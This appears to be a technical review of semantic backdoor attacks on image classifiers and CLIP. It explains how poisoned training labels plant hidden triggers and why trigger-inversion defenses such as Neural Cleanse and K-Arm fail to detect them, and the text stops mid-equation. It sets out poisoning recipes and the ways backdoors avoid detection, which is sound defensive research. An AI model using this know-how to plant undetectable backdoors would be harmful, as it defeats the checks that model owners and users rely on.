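# Why semantic backdoor triggers defeat trigger inversion and input purification

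## Semantic triggers and the defenses they are tested against

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "car", "frog" or a person's name. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes the classifier return a label an attacker chose in advance when a picture contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger. On other pictures, the classifier works as its users expect. Research on backdoors began with triggers that an attacker adds to the picture, typically a small block of pixels in a corner, and most defenses date from that work. A semantic trigger is a feature that has its own meaning in the scene, such as a car's green colour or a person's sunglasses. The common defenses search for traces of something added to the picture, but some semantic triggers are already part of the original scene.

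### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

A network learns to classify from a training set of labeled pictures. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels, whether or not the labels are correct, so someone who controls part of the training set can teach the network an extra rule. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described this danger for customers who outsource training or download a trained network. One of their networks, which classified US traffic signs, learned to mistake a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%, so a customer who checked it on a private set of test pictures would see nothing wrong.

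The recipe is short, and Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, set it out as background to one of the first defenses. The attacker picks a target label and a pattern, stamps the pattern on a random subset of the training images, changes the labels of those images to the target label, and trains the network on the whole mixture. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the resulting training objective as a sum of two parts:

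minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yₜ)

Here θ is the network's weights and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first sum runs over clean images xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ. The second runs over images x′ⱼ that contain the trigger, all with the target label yₜ. A large network can make both sums small at once, as long as the two groups of images are easy to tell apart.

The target class is yₜ. Some attacks cause the model to classify every triggered input as yₜ, regardless of its true class. Others affect only triggered inputs from one class, called the victim class. For example, an attack might cause the model to misclassify green cars but not green trucks.

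Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker wants it to stay at the level of an honest model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual formula for it:

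attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x; τ)) = target class ]

where f is the model, x a test image and T an operation that puts the trigger τ on it. With a stamped pattern, T can turn every picture in the test set into a triggered one. An attack that relies on the colour of photographed cars has no such operation, so the experimenters must find photographs that already show the feature, and there may be very few.

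### A stamped patch and a green car

The stamped pattern has a simple algebra. *UNICORN* (2023), a framework for reconstructing triggers, writes the triggered image as

x′ = (1 − m)x + m t

where x is the clean image, t is the pattern and m is a mask with one value for each pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0 the original pixel stays. For a white square in the bottom right corner, m is 1 on the square and 0 everywhere else. Every triggered image thus comes with a clean counterpart, the same image without the trigger, and the two differ in the masked pixels and nowhere else. Since m and t do not change from image to image, a defender also has one fixed thing to look for. *UNICORN* extends the formula to other triggers, such as slight warps of the whole picture, by moving the image into a different representation before mixing in the pattern. Even in that wider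 form the triggered image is a function of a clean one.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced the green car trigger in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). They searched the cars in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, for unusual features and found 30 that were green, 21 with racing stripes and 12 in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Their attacker labelled these pictures "bird" and left the pixels unchanged, apart from adding some random noise to help the network generalise. The attack targeted federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. A single malicious participant brought the backdoor to almost 100% success in one round by scaling up its contribution.

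That figure comes from only three photographs per feature, which the experimenters held back from training. For each feature, they tested the model on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of those photographs. The near-perfect score shows that the network had learned the relabelled pictures and others very similar to them. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor works on green cars in general.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, moved the attack to ordinary training on a single data set and relabelled its green cars as frogs. Defense researchers had not always counted such attacks as backdoors. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as behaviour that appears if and only if someone adds a specific trigger to an input, and they class mislabelling (a photograph of Obama labelled "Bill Gates") as a different, older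 attack. A green car labelled "frog" is a mislabelled natural photograph, but it also creates a backdoor in practice, because the model gives the wrong label to new photographs with the same feature.

### The formal definition

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, characterise a backdoor attacker by a target label, a key, and a function that generates from the key a set of images for the network to misclassify. If the key is a picture of a pair of glasses, the function pastes the glasses onto faces. Sun and colleagues keep this scheme, write it as (t, k, G), and call the attack a semantic backdoor when it meets two conditions:

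1. The key k is a natural feature of the input space.
2. The generating function G does not modify the input.

Under the second condition, G can only select existing images that have the feature, and the attacker changes only their labels.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, make the same distinction in terms of inputs. Let X be the images that the model receives in normal use and X* the images that set off the backdoor. For a pixel pattern, a function μ turns images from X into images in X*, and the two sets do not overlap. For a semantic trigger, X* lies inside X, so an unmodified photograph of a green car can set off the backdoor without any action by the attacker. The main task and the backdoor also require different labels for the same images. The attacker has to keep X* small because the network otherwise cannot be accurate on both tasks,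 so the examples tend to be rare features.

A trigger that G only selects, such as a green car, has no clean counterpart, because nobody has the same photograph with the car in red. Repainting the car in an image editor would create a new picture, and choosing the replacement colour would require knowing that colour was the trigger. The green also shares its pixels with the car, so masking it would remove the car too. Many defenses compare an image with and without a suspected trigger, or search for one change that turns any clean image into a triggered one. Both methods depend on a pair of clean and triggered images, which does not exist for a green car.

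### What researchers call semantic

Published work uses the word "semantic" for several different things, and they do not all lack a clean counterpart.

An attribute trigger is a property of the subject or scene that is already in the picture, such as the colour of a car or the wall behind it. Sun and colleagues' definition describes this kind of trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) likewise distinguishes artificial backdoors, which use patterns that an attacker adds, from semantic ones, which exploit natural features, and gives green cars as the example.

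An object trigger is a separate thing that somebody wears, places in the scene or edits into the picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues already allowed for it, since their attacker may prefer a special hat or pair of glasses that nobody else owns and so decide when the backdoor goes off. Researchers have produced object triggers in three ways that matter for a defender:

- **Pasting.** Chen and colleagues copied a picture of purple sunglasses onto faces, pixel for pixel. With 57 such pictures in a training set of around 600,000 they reached a success rate above 90%. The operation is the patch formula again, with a mask in the shape of the glasses.
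- **Editing with a generative model.** Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific and Compatible Triggers*, had an image generator add a red flower to photographs of dogs, with a shape, size and position that fit each picture. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses the same approach to make people appear to wear black sunglasses and to put a small blue cap above traffic signs. No fixed mask and pattern describe these triggers, but the unedited photograph still exists.
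- **Wearing.** A person puts on real sunglasses and somebody takes a photograph. There is no identical picture without them, though the same person can pose again bare-faced.

The network responds similarly to pasted and worn triggers. When Wenger and colleagues trained face recognition models on pictures with digitally inserted sunglasses and bandanas, people wearing the real objects activated the backdoor about as well as the inserted images did.

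An overlay trigger is a recognisable picture blended faintly over the whole image. The standard example, also from Chen and colleagues, is a Hello Kitty cartoon. Their formula is αk + (1 − α)x, where k is the cartoon and α sets how strongly it shows. This is the patch formula with the mask equal to α at every pixel. In a comparison of attacks, Wang, Chen and colleagues still mark the blended picture as semantic because the cartoon depicts something. For a defender, it has most of the properties of a patch, since the same fixed image lies over every triggered input and each of these inputs has a clean counterpart.

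Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) adopt a fourth usage in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, where the attacker adds a whole unrelated category of pictures to one class. They note that this differs from the usual notion of a backdoor.

Authors draw these boundaries differently. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov group physical objects with pixel patterns because both require the attacker to add something at the time of use. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues lists clothing colour, accessories, background objects and edited-in flowers as semantic, and it discusses the eyeglass frames of Chen and colleagues both among patches and among semantic triggers. A claim that a defense handles "semantic triggers" therefore means little unless the reader knows which trigger the experimenters used. Object and overlay triggers are also easier to study than attribute triggers. Wang,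 Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who relies on attributes depends on what the data set contains, whereas an editing tool can produce as many triggered pictures as an experiment needs.

### Where a defender can act

A defender can act on the data before training, on the finished model after training, or on each new input during use. Trigger inversion is applied after training. It reconstructs a possible trigger by searching for an input change that makes the model assign many clean images to one class. Input purification is applied during use, and alters each input before classification to disable any trigger it contains. Defenses at each stage make a characteristic assumption about the trigger.

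| Where the defender acts | What the defender has | Usual assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The images and their labels, often with a model trained on them | Triggered images produce different activity inside the network from clean images with the same label, so they stand out as a group |
| Finished model | The weights and a small set of clean images | One small change, the same for every image, moves clean images of any class into the target class |
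| Incoming input | One image at a time and access to the model | The trigger is separable from the rest of the image: it keeps working when the defender disturbs the content around it, or it breaks under changes that the content survives |

A white square in a corner fits all three rows. Whether a natural feature fits any of them depends on the feature and the network, and can only be determined by experiment. Much of the evidence comes from two sets of test models. Wenger and colleagues used objects that people wear as triggers, which work on anybody, while Sun and colleagues used attributes that work only on a single victim class.

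### The face recognition models of Wenger and colleagues

Wenger and colleagues wanted to know whether everyday objects could serve as triggers without any digital manipulation. No public data set had the same object on many different people, so they made one. Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors against varied backgrounds, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), a strip of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The data set contains 3,205 photographs, 535 of them clean and 2,670 showing an object.

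The models had to recognise which of ten volunteers was in a picture. The experimenters started from three existing face recognition networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, and retrained only their last layers. For each object, they added photographs of volunteers wearing it, all labelled as one target person, until these made up 25% of the training data. They repeated the attack with each of the ten people as the target and averaged the results. Models without a backdoor were 99 to 100% accurate, and they labelled pictures with an object as the target about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten people.

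With VGG16, the attack succeeded on 98 to 100% of triggered photographs for six of the seven objects, and clean accuracy stayed at 98% or more. On ResNet50, the same six succeeded 95 to 100% of the time, though clean accuracy dropped to 90% with some of them. Results on DenseNet varied more, and white tape succeeded only 81% of the time. The seventh object, earrings, succeeded 69% of the time on VGG16 and lowered clean accuracy to 92%. The experimenters traced this to the earrings' position, because these networks rely mainly on the centre of the face. When the experimenters digitally moved the earrings onto the face, success rose to 99%. Their tests of defenses leave out the earrings and cover the other six objects, with ten target people each.

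Two features of this design limit how far its results generalize. The attack poisoned a quarter of the training data, a very large share compared with the 30 green cars among the tens of thousands of images in CIFAR-10. The poisoned photographs also came from all ten volunteers, so the object overrides the identity of whoever wears it, and in that respect the attack is more like a stamped patch than a green car. The experimenters also tested a weaker attacker, who controlled 10 of 75 classes. Sunglasses still triggered the backdoor every time, while the success rate for white tape fell to 68%.

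### The 21 networks of Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues based each backdoor in their test set on an attribute, such as a car being green. They chose the attribute by hand, picked a target class at random, changed the label of every training image with that attribute to the target class, and trained the network on the result. The network therefore never saw a green car labelled as a car.

The set covers six public image collections. CIFAR-10 appears twice, with a smaller and a larger version of the same architecture, so there are seven groups. Each group has two backdoored networks and one clean network, for a total of 14 backdoored and 7 clean. The table shows one backdoored network from each collection, with the smaller version for CIFAR-10.

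| Image collection | Trigger | Victim → target | Accuracy of the clean network | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | Green car | Car → frog | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | Keep-left sign with a dark background | Keep left → end of speed limit | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | T-shirt with horizontal stripes | T-shirt → pullover | 90% | 91% | 94% |
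| MNIST-M (digits on photographs) | Digit 8 on a blue background | 8 → 3 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| ASL Alphabet (hand signs) | Sign for A in good light | A → E | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | Kangaroo on grass | Kangaroo → face | 85% | 82% | 100% |

Across all 14 backdoored networks, the success rate is between 83% and 100%, and clean accuracy is at most four percentage points lower than in the matching clean network. The success rate is lowest for cars in front of a striped wall on the larger CIFAR-10 network, although the same trigger worked every time on the smaller one.

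These triggers vary more than the green car example suggests. Some belong to the subject, like the stripes on a shirt, and others to the background or the lighting. They must also differ in rarity, since good lighting is common in a collection of hand sign images. With only seven clean networks, a single false alarm changes a detector's false alarm rate by 14 percentage points.

The defender in this set-up receives a trained network from a third party and can inspect its weights but cannot influence its training. The defender also has a small sample of clean images, equal to 5% of the training set's size in the experiments. Sun and colleagues do not assume that any of these images shows the trigger.

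## Neural Cleanse and the search for a small pixel pattern

A defender who receives a finished network does not know whether it has a backdoor, which class an attacker might have targeted, or what the trigger looks like. Defenders use trigger inversion to try to infer all of this from the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues designed the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, for small patterns such as a white square in a corner, and it works well on those. When researchers tested it on natural features used as triggers, it usually detected no backdoor or flagged the wrong class.

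### How the search works

Suppose that a network has a backdoor with a white square as its trigger and "frog" as its target class. To make a clean network label a photograph of a truck "frog", someone would have to change much of the photograph. In the backdoored network a square of 4 × 4 pixels is enough, and the same square works on photographs of cats and ships. This makes the target class unusually easy to reach. Wang and colleagues express the idea as

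δ(all → yₜ) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all → y) for every other class y

Here δ(all → yₜ) is the smallest change that moves images of every class into the target class yₜ, and |T| is the size of the trigger. The left-hand inequality holds because the trigger is itself such a change, so the smallest one cannot be larger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption. Wang and colleagues expect attackers to keep their triggers small to avoid notice.

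Neural Cleanse looks for this smallest change with the patch formula, x′ = (1 − m)x + m t. The defender treats the mask m and the pattern t as unknowns, keeps the network's weights fixed, and solves the following problem for a class y:

minimise over m and t: Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)x + m t), y) + λ Σ mᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the defender's clean images x and is small when the network f assigns the altered images to class y. The second sum adds up the mask values over all pixels. This is the mask's L1 norm, which measures how much of the picture the pattern covers. A 4 × 4 square at full strength has a norm of 16, and the same square at half strength has a norm of 8. Because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the search can adjust each one gradually by following the gradient of the loss, as in ordinary training.

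The number λ controls how heavily the search penalizes larger masks. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that adding the pattern still makes the network classify more than 99% of the clean images as class y. The result is the smallest mask the search can find that meets this threshold. The defender then repeats the search with every other class as the target, so a ten-class network yields ten masks.

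### The outlier test

Every class yields some mask, even if no attacker targeted it, because a large enough pattern can make a network predict any class. Neural Cleanse therefore checks whether one mask is much smaller than the rest.

Take a network with ten classes and invented mask norms of 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 97, 101, 99, 103 and 30. The calculation has four steps:

1. The median of the ten norms is 99.5.
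2. The distances from the median are 4.5, 1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 69.5. Their own median, the median absolute deviation, is 2.5.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 3.7. The constant makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.
4. Dividing each distance by 3.7 gives the anomaly index. The class with the norm of 30 has an index of about 19, and no other class exceeds 1.2.

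Neural Cleanse flags a class when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here it flags the last class, and the defender concludes that a backdoor targets that class.

If the 30 is replaced by 97, the median and the median absolute deviation stay the same, the highest index in the list is 1.2, and the network passes as clean. A backdoor produces this second list whenever it gives the pixel search no shortcut, even if its attack success rate is 100%.

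Whether Neural Cleanse flags a class also depends on how much the norms of the clean classes vary. If the other nine norms were 40, 60, 75, 90, 100, 110, 125, 140 and 160, the norm of 30 would have an index of only 1.3. In the first list, where the norms are closer together, even a norm of 92 in place of the 30 would raise an alarm.

### What the search recovers from patches

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the picture. The other two came from an earlier attack, whose designers had computed triggers covering 7% of the picture to excite particular neurons. Neural Cleanse gave all six networks an anomaly index above 3 and the matching clean networks an index below 2. It flagged the true target class every time, but in a face recognition network with 1,283 people it also flagged 23 classes that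 had no backdoor.

When the trigger was a white square, the recovered pattern resembled it. On traffic signs, the recovered mask had a norm of 14.7, compared with 16 for the attacker's square, and lay in the same corner. The experimenters chose a white square partly because nothing like it occurs naturally in the images, so these tests excluded natural features as triggers by design.

The two larger triggers gave a more surprising result. For one of them, the recovered mask had a norm of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. It lay in a different part of the picture and looked nothing like the attacker's pattern, but it set off the backdoor just as reliably. Neural Cleanse therefore only needs to find some small, fixed pattern with the same effect as the attacker's trigger, and a semantic backdoor could in principle leave one. So reasoning from the method's assumptions can show why success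 on green cars would be a matter of luck, but not whether the method actually fails on them.

A recovered pattern can also be used to repair the network. Wang and colleagues stamp it on some clean images, keep the correct labels, and briefly train the network on them. This "unlearning" reduced attack success from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six networks. A defender who recovered the wrong pattern, or a pattern for the wrong class, would train the network to ignore something harmless.

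### Assumption 1: the trigger is small

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all, and the white square covers 16 of them. If a car fills half of an image and half of the car is painted metal, a mask that completely replaces the paint would need a norm of about 256, sixteen times that of the square.

Wang and colleagues tested larger triggers by gradually enlarging the white square on traffic sign pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. Once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, the target class's mask was no smaller than those of the clean classes, and the anomaly index dropped below 2. The limit varies with the task. Neural Cleanse still found triggers that covered 39% of the picture in the network with 1,283 faces, but on handwritten digits, with ten classes, the limit was only 18%. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. The more classes a network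 has to distinguish, the larger the pattern needed to force all images into a clean class, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) explains that a large mask is weak evidence of a backdoor because ordinary class features can also change the network's prediction. Pasting a whole cat onto a photograph will probably make the network answer "cat", even without a backdoor. If the search has to change a quarter of the picture to make the network classify every image as a frog, the defender cannot tell whether the search has found a trigger or only produced something that looks like a frog.

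### Assumption 2: one pattern in one place works on every image

The search uses the same mask and pattern for every image, which exactly matches an attack that stamps a square on each picture. But green cars appear at different positions, distances and angles, and in many shades. A green rectangle in the middle of the picture would cover the door of one car, the windscreen of another and the sky above a third.

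A search could avoid the problem of position by tinting the whole picture green, but a tint at 30% strength over all 1,024 pixels has a norm of about 307, which conflicts with the limit on size.

Even a stamped pattern is harder for Neural Cleanse to remove when it can appear in several places. Wang and colleagues gave a traffic sign network nine backdoors with the same target, each triggered by an identical white square in a different position. One run of Neural Cleanse found and repaired only one of them. Three runs of search and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%, probably because the squares looked alike and removing some weakened the others. A semantic trigger such as a green car has no fixed set of positions for repeated runs to work through.

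### Assumption 3: the trigger works on images from every class

When Neural Cleanse tests "frog" as a possible target, it searches for one pattern that makes the model classify over 99% of clean images from the nine other classes as frogs. The green car backdoor affects only cars, which make up 11% of those images if the classes are equally common. A pattern that exploited the backdoor perfectly would still have to change the model's prediction on the other 89% without using the backdoor, which would take a mask about as large as the one required for a class with no backdoor.

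Wang and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed running a separate search for every pair of classes, using only images from the suspected victim class. A ten-class network then needs 90 searches instead of 10, and a network with 101 classes needs 10,100. They tested this approach on a single backdoor, between two handwritten digits, and it worked.

For each type of trigger, Cheng and colleagues mixed 20 backdoored networks with 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The standard version of Neural Cleanse sorted 88% of the networks correctly when the triggers worked on every class, but only 53% when they worked on one victim class. Both groups used stamped patches, which suggests that restricting a backdoor to one class is enough to hide it from this version of the search, even when the trigger is the kind of artificial pattern the method is designed to find.

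### Assumption 4: the trigger consists of replaced pixels

The patch formula computes each new pixel from that pixel's old value and two fixed numbers, its mask value m and its pattern colour t. Suppose the same pixel is mid-grey in two photographs, but it is part of a grey car's door in one and part of the road beside a car in the other. Repainting the car should turn the door green and leave the road unchanged. The formula gives both pixels the same new colour, whatever the values of m and t. No mask and pattern can therefore express "make the car green", because the right change depends on what the pixel shows.

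The same limit applies to some of the simpler triggers in Sun and colleagues' test set, such as a hand sign in good light. Brightening a picture multiplies its pixel values, which increases its contrast. The formula multiplies each old value by 1 − m, which is at most 1, so a uniform mask can wash the picture out with white but cannot raise its contrast.

Cheng and colleagues also tested triggers that transform the whole picture. Neural Cleanse classified 55% of the networks correctly when the trigger was a photo filter called Nashville, 45% with a filter called Toaster, and 65% with a slight warping of the image. Filters and warps are both large and hard to write as replaced pixels, and these scores do not show which property lowered accuracy more. They do show that the method can do no better than guessing even when the trigger, unlike a green car, is a fixed operation on a clean image.

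### K-Arm: a better schedule for the same search

Searching every pair of classes is slow. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a network with 23 classes in 15 hours. Wang and colleagues had suggested running every search for a few steps and continuing only with the classes that have the smallest masks. Shen and colleagues found that this shortcut often discards the true target too early, because its mask starts out large. With the shortcut, Neural Cleanse was right on only 58% of their networks.

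K-Arm treats the choice of what to search next as a gambling problem. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which arm to pull next, given the results so far. For K-Arm, each arm is one search. A network with N classes has N arms for triggers that work on every class and N(N − 1) arms for pairs of victim and target, which makes N² in total, or 100 for CIFAR-10. The method proceeds as follows:

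1. In a warm-up phase, K-Arm runs every search for two rounds and records the size of each mask. A screening step removes arms that look unpromising.
2. K-Arm then selects one arm per round. The selection is partly random, but it favours searches whose masks are already small and are still shrinking quickly.
3. It stops when some mask is small enough or when time runs out.

Searches for clean classes tend to make early progress and then stall. K-Arm then switches to another class, so it still searches a target class whose early progress is slow.

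K-Arm also checks for symmetry. Cats and dogs look alike, so a small pattern can often make a model without a backdoor classify a cat as a dog, and an equally small one can make it classify a dog as a cat. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction. When K-Arm searches for a trigger from one class to another, it therefore also searches the opposite direction, and it discounts the pair if small patterns work both ways.

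Shen and colleagues tested the method on about 4,000 networks from TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. It was 31% more accurate than Neural Cleanse and much faster. Most of the networks had stamped triggers, and the paper leaves filters and other large triggers to future work.

K-Arm drops only one of the four assumptions, that the trigger works on every class. It uses the same formula for the altered image and the same penalty on mask size. For the green car, K-Arm includes a search from "car" to "frog", which Neural Cleanse lacks. That search will stand out only if a small, fixed pattern turns ordinary cars into frogs.

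### Results on objects that people wear

Wenger and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their backdoored face recognition models, ten for each object.

| Object | Models flagged, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 6 |
| White tape | 3 |
| Sunglasses | 1 |
| Outlined tattoo | 0 |
| Filled-in tattoo | 0 |
| Bandana | 0 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of the 60 models. Three of its developers, Yao, Zheng and Zhao, also worked on this study, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the poor result.

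These triggers work on every volunteer, so the assumption about every class holds. Trigger size explains part of the pattern in the table. Sunglasses and a bandana cover much of the face, and Neural Cleanse missed nearly all of the models that used them, while it caught more of those that used stickers or tape. The tattoos are an exception, because Wenger and colleagues describe them as similar in size to the earrings, yet Neural Cleanse missed all 20 tattoo models. A small trigger is evidently not enough for detection. One possible reason is that a tattoo in a real photograph shifts and changes with pose and light, so no single set of pixels represents it. But the same is true of a sticker, and the experiment does not separate the possible causes.

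The rates count alarms on backdoored models only. They do not measure how often Neural Cleanse would flag a clean model for the same ten faces, or whether an alarm identified the right person. The alarm rate of six out of ten for the dot stickers is therefore an upper limit on how often the method correctly identified that backdoor.

### Results on attributes

Sun and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and K-Arm on all 21 of their networks. These networks are harder for Neural Cleanse because each backdoor affects a single victim class.

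| Outcome | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, correctly identified | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Backdoored, alarm for the wrong class or pair | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Backdoored, no alarm | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Clean, false alarm | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Two of the backdoored networks had the green car as their trigger, and both methods passed both of them as clean.

Neural Cleanse raised an alarm on only one backdoored network, whose trigger was a striped wall behind a car and whose target was "truck". It flagged class 3 ("cat") instead. It flagged the same class in both clean CIFAR-10 networks, so the alarm almost certainly had nothing to do with the backdoor. Neural Cleanse raised alarms on 43% of the clean networks and 7% of the backdoored ones. With so few networks the exact percentages mean little, but they give no evidence that an alarm helps detect a semantic backdoor.

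The Neural Cleanse results list a target class but no victim class, which indicates that Sun and colleagues used the standard search over all classes at once. None of their backdoors works from all classes, so the failure, taken alone, might show only that they left out the pairwise search. But K-Arm does search pairs, and it still identified no backdoor correctly. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the other assumptions matter too.

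K-Arm raised alarms on 50% of backdoored networks, but also on 43% of clean ones. In both backdoored hand sign networks it reported the signs for M and N, which look much alike, although the real backdoors led from A to E and from Z to L. For all three networks trained on Caltech-101, one of them clean, it reported the same two categories of face photographs. One of these alarms included the right target class, but this was a coincidence, since the clean network produced the same pair. The symmetry check is meant to remove such look-alike pairs, but it did not remove these.

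Sun and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse fails because natural features have no fixed size and are often not small. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate size as the cause, since a green car also has no fixed position and can't be described as a set of replaced pixels. They ran both methods as baselines for their own detector, and other settings might have reduced the false alarms, but tuning seems unlikely to have raised 0 out of 14 to a usable score.

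### Filters and facial expressions

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) set out to violate the assumption that a trigger is small. They trained eight face recognition models, each to distinguish ten people. For four of the models, the trigger was a filter from the phone app FaceApp that makes a person look older or younger, adds makeup, or adds a smile. The filters changed between 78% and 88% of the image, twice as much as the largest trigger Neural Cleanse had detected. To people, the filtered images look like normal social media pictures.

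The other four models used real facial expressions as triggers: a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. These are attribute triggers, but unlike the green car, they work on every person in the data set. Each filter attack, by contrast, makes the model mistake one specific person for another specific person.

Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong person as the target for seven of the eight models and was right only about the one with the arched-eyebrows trigger. A defender who picked one of ten people at random for each model would do about as well.

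Sarkar and colleagues also tested on clean images the pattern that the search had produced for the true target class. If only the outlier test on mask sizes had failed, this pattern should still have worked as a trigger. It looked like random noise, and its success rate was 0% for all four filters and the real smile, 10% for arched eyebrows and the open mouth, and 50% for narrowed eyes. In most of these models, then, even a defender who knew the target class would have had no working trigger to use for repair.

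The backdoors in this study were weaker than those of Sun and colleagues. At the highest level of poisoning, the filters succeeded on 68 to 95% of triggered images and the expressions on 60 to 90%, with only ten triggered test photographs per expression. A weakly learned backdoor may be harder to find whatever its trigger. This concern applies least to the young-age filter, which succeeded 95% of the time but which Neural Cleanse also attributed to the wrong person.

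### The wrong class on CLIP

More recent work applies the same idea to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common space and classifies an image by finding the closest caption. InverTune, a defense from 2026, first computes a small adversarial patch, a pattern that disturbs the model's output as strongly as possible. It adds the patch to clean images and takes the class the model then returns most often as the likely target of the backdoor. The later steps, which reconstruct a trigger and retrain part of the model, all rely on that choice.

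Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, tested InverTune on a trigger that is not a patch. They first used a CLIP model with a backdoor whose trigger was a local patch and whose target was "banana". InverTune identified the target correctly, as 76% of the patched images came out as "banana". They then rebuilt the backdoor, changing only the trigger, which now spread over the whole image. This time, 73% of the patched images came out as "screen" and hardly any as "banana".

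Choosing the wrong target class also weakened InverTune's repair. The attack with the global trigger succeeded 94% of the time before any defense and 73% of the time after InverTune ran with "screen" as the target. When the experimenters gave InverTune the correct target by hand, the success rate fell to 3%, with the same accuracy on clean images. Since the two runs differed only in the target class, the wrong class explains nearly all of the failure. InverTune made a similar error on a second attack with a global trigger. It picked "maraca" when the true target was "mushroom", and the attack still worked on 56% of images after the repair.

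The attackers computed these adversarial triggers numerically to manipulate the model, and every triggered image has a clean counterpart, so the experiment doesn't directly test semantic triggers such as green cars. The triggers were global without being natural, two properties that usually occur together in natural features, and making them global was enough on its own to lead a patch-based search to the wrong class. A semantic trigger such as good lighting or a grass background also extends over much of the image, so it could plausibly cause the same error, although nobody has yet run this controlled comparison with one.

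## Trigger inversion in feature space

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger among the pixels, where a green hatchback photographed from the side and a green van photographed from the front have little in common. Their activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes from its input, may be much more similar. In later layers, an activation often responds to something recognisable, such as a colour, a texture or a wheel. If some activation rises whenever a picture shows green paint, then "green" is roughly the same shift in every picture, even though the pixels differ. A search for one fixed change to the activations could then find a trigger that no fixed change to the pixels can express.

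Four detection methods published between 2022 and 2024 build on this idea: FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BAN. They catch many triggers that Neural Cleanse misses, including photo filters and warps. None of their main experiments includes an attribute trigger, so the evidence on whether they would detect a green car trigger comes from how they work and from tests with related triggers.

All four methods split the network f into two parts, so that f(x) = B(A(x)). A turns the image x into the activations of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, and B turns those activations into a label.

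### FeatureRE: fixed values for a few activations

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, start from the fact that a stamped trigger works whatever else the picture shows. They infer that the network keeps the trigger's activations separate from those for ordinary content. Once a few particular activations reach particular values, the network returns the target class, and the other activations no longer matter. The activation patterns that meet this condition form a flat surface, which they call a hyperplane:

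H = { a : m a = m t }

Here a is the full set of activations, m is a mask that selects a few of them, and t holds the values those activations must take.

A hypothetical network has only four activations, which respond to car shapes, truck shapes, fur and white squares, in that order. A picture of a truck gives (0, 6, 0, 0) and a picture of a cat gives (0, 0, 7, 0). If a white square triggers the backdoor, setting only the last value to 9 is enough to make the network classify both pictures as frogs.

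Wang, Mei and colleagues looked for this pattern in CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor. They picked the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most for the backdoor. Most triggered images activated those neurons to a similar degree, and clean images did not.

FeatureRE, their detection method, searches for the hyperplane by solving

minimise over F and m: Σ ℓ(B((1 − m)a + m t), yₜ)

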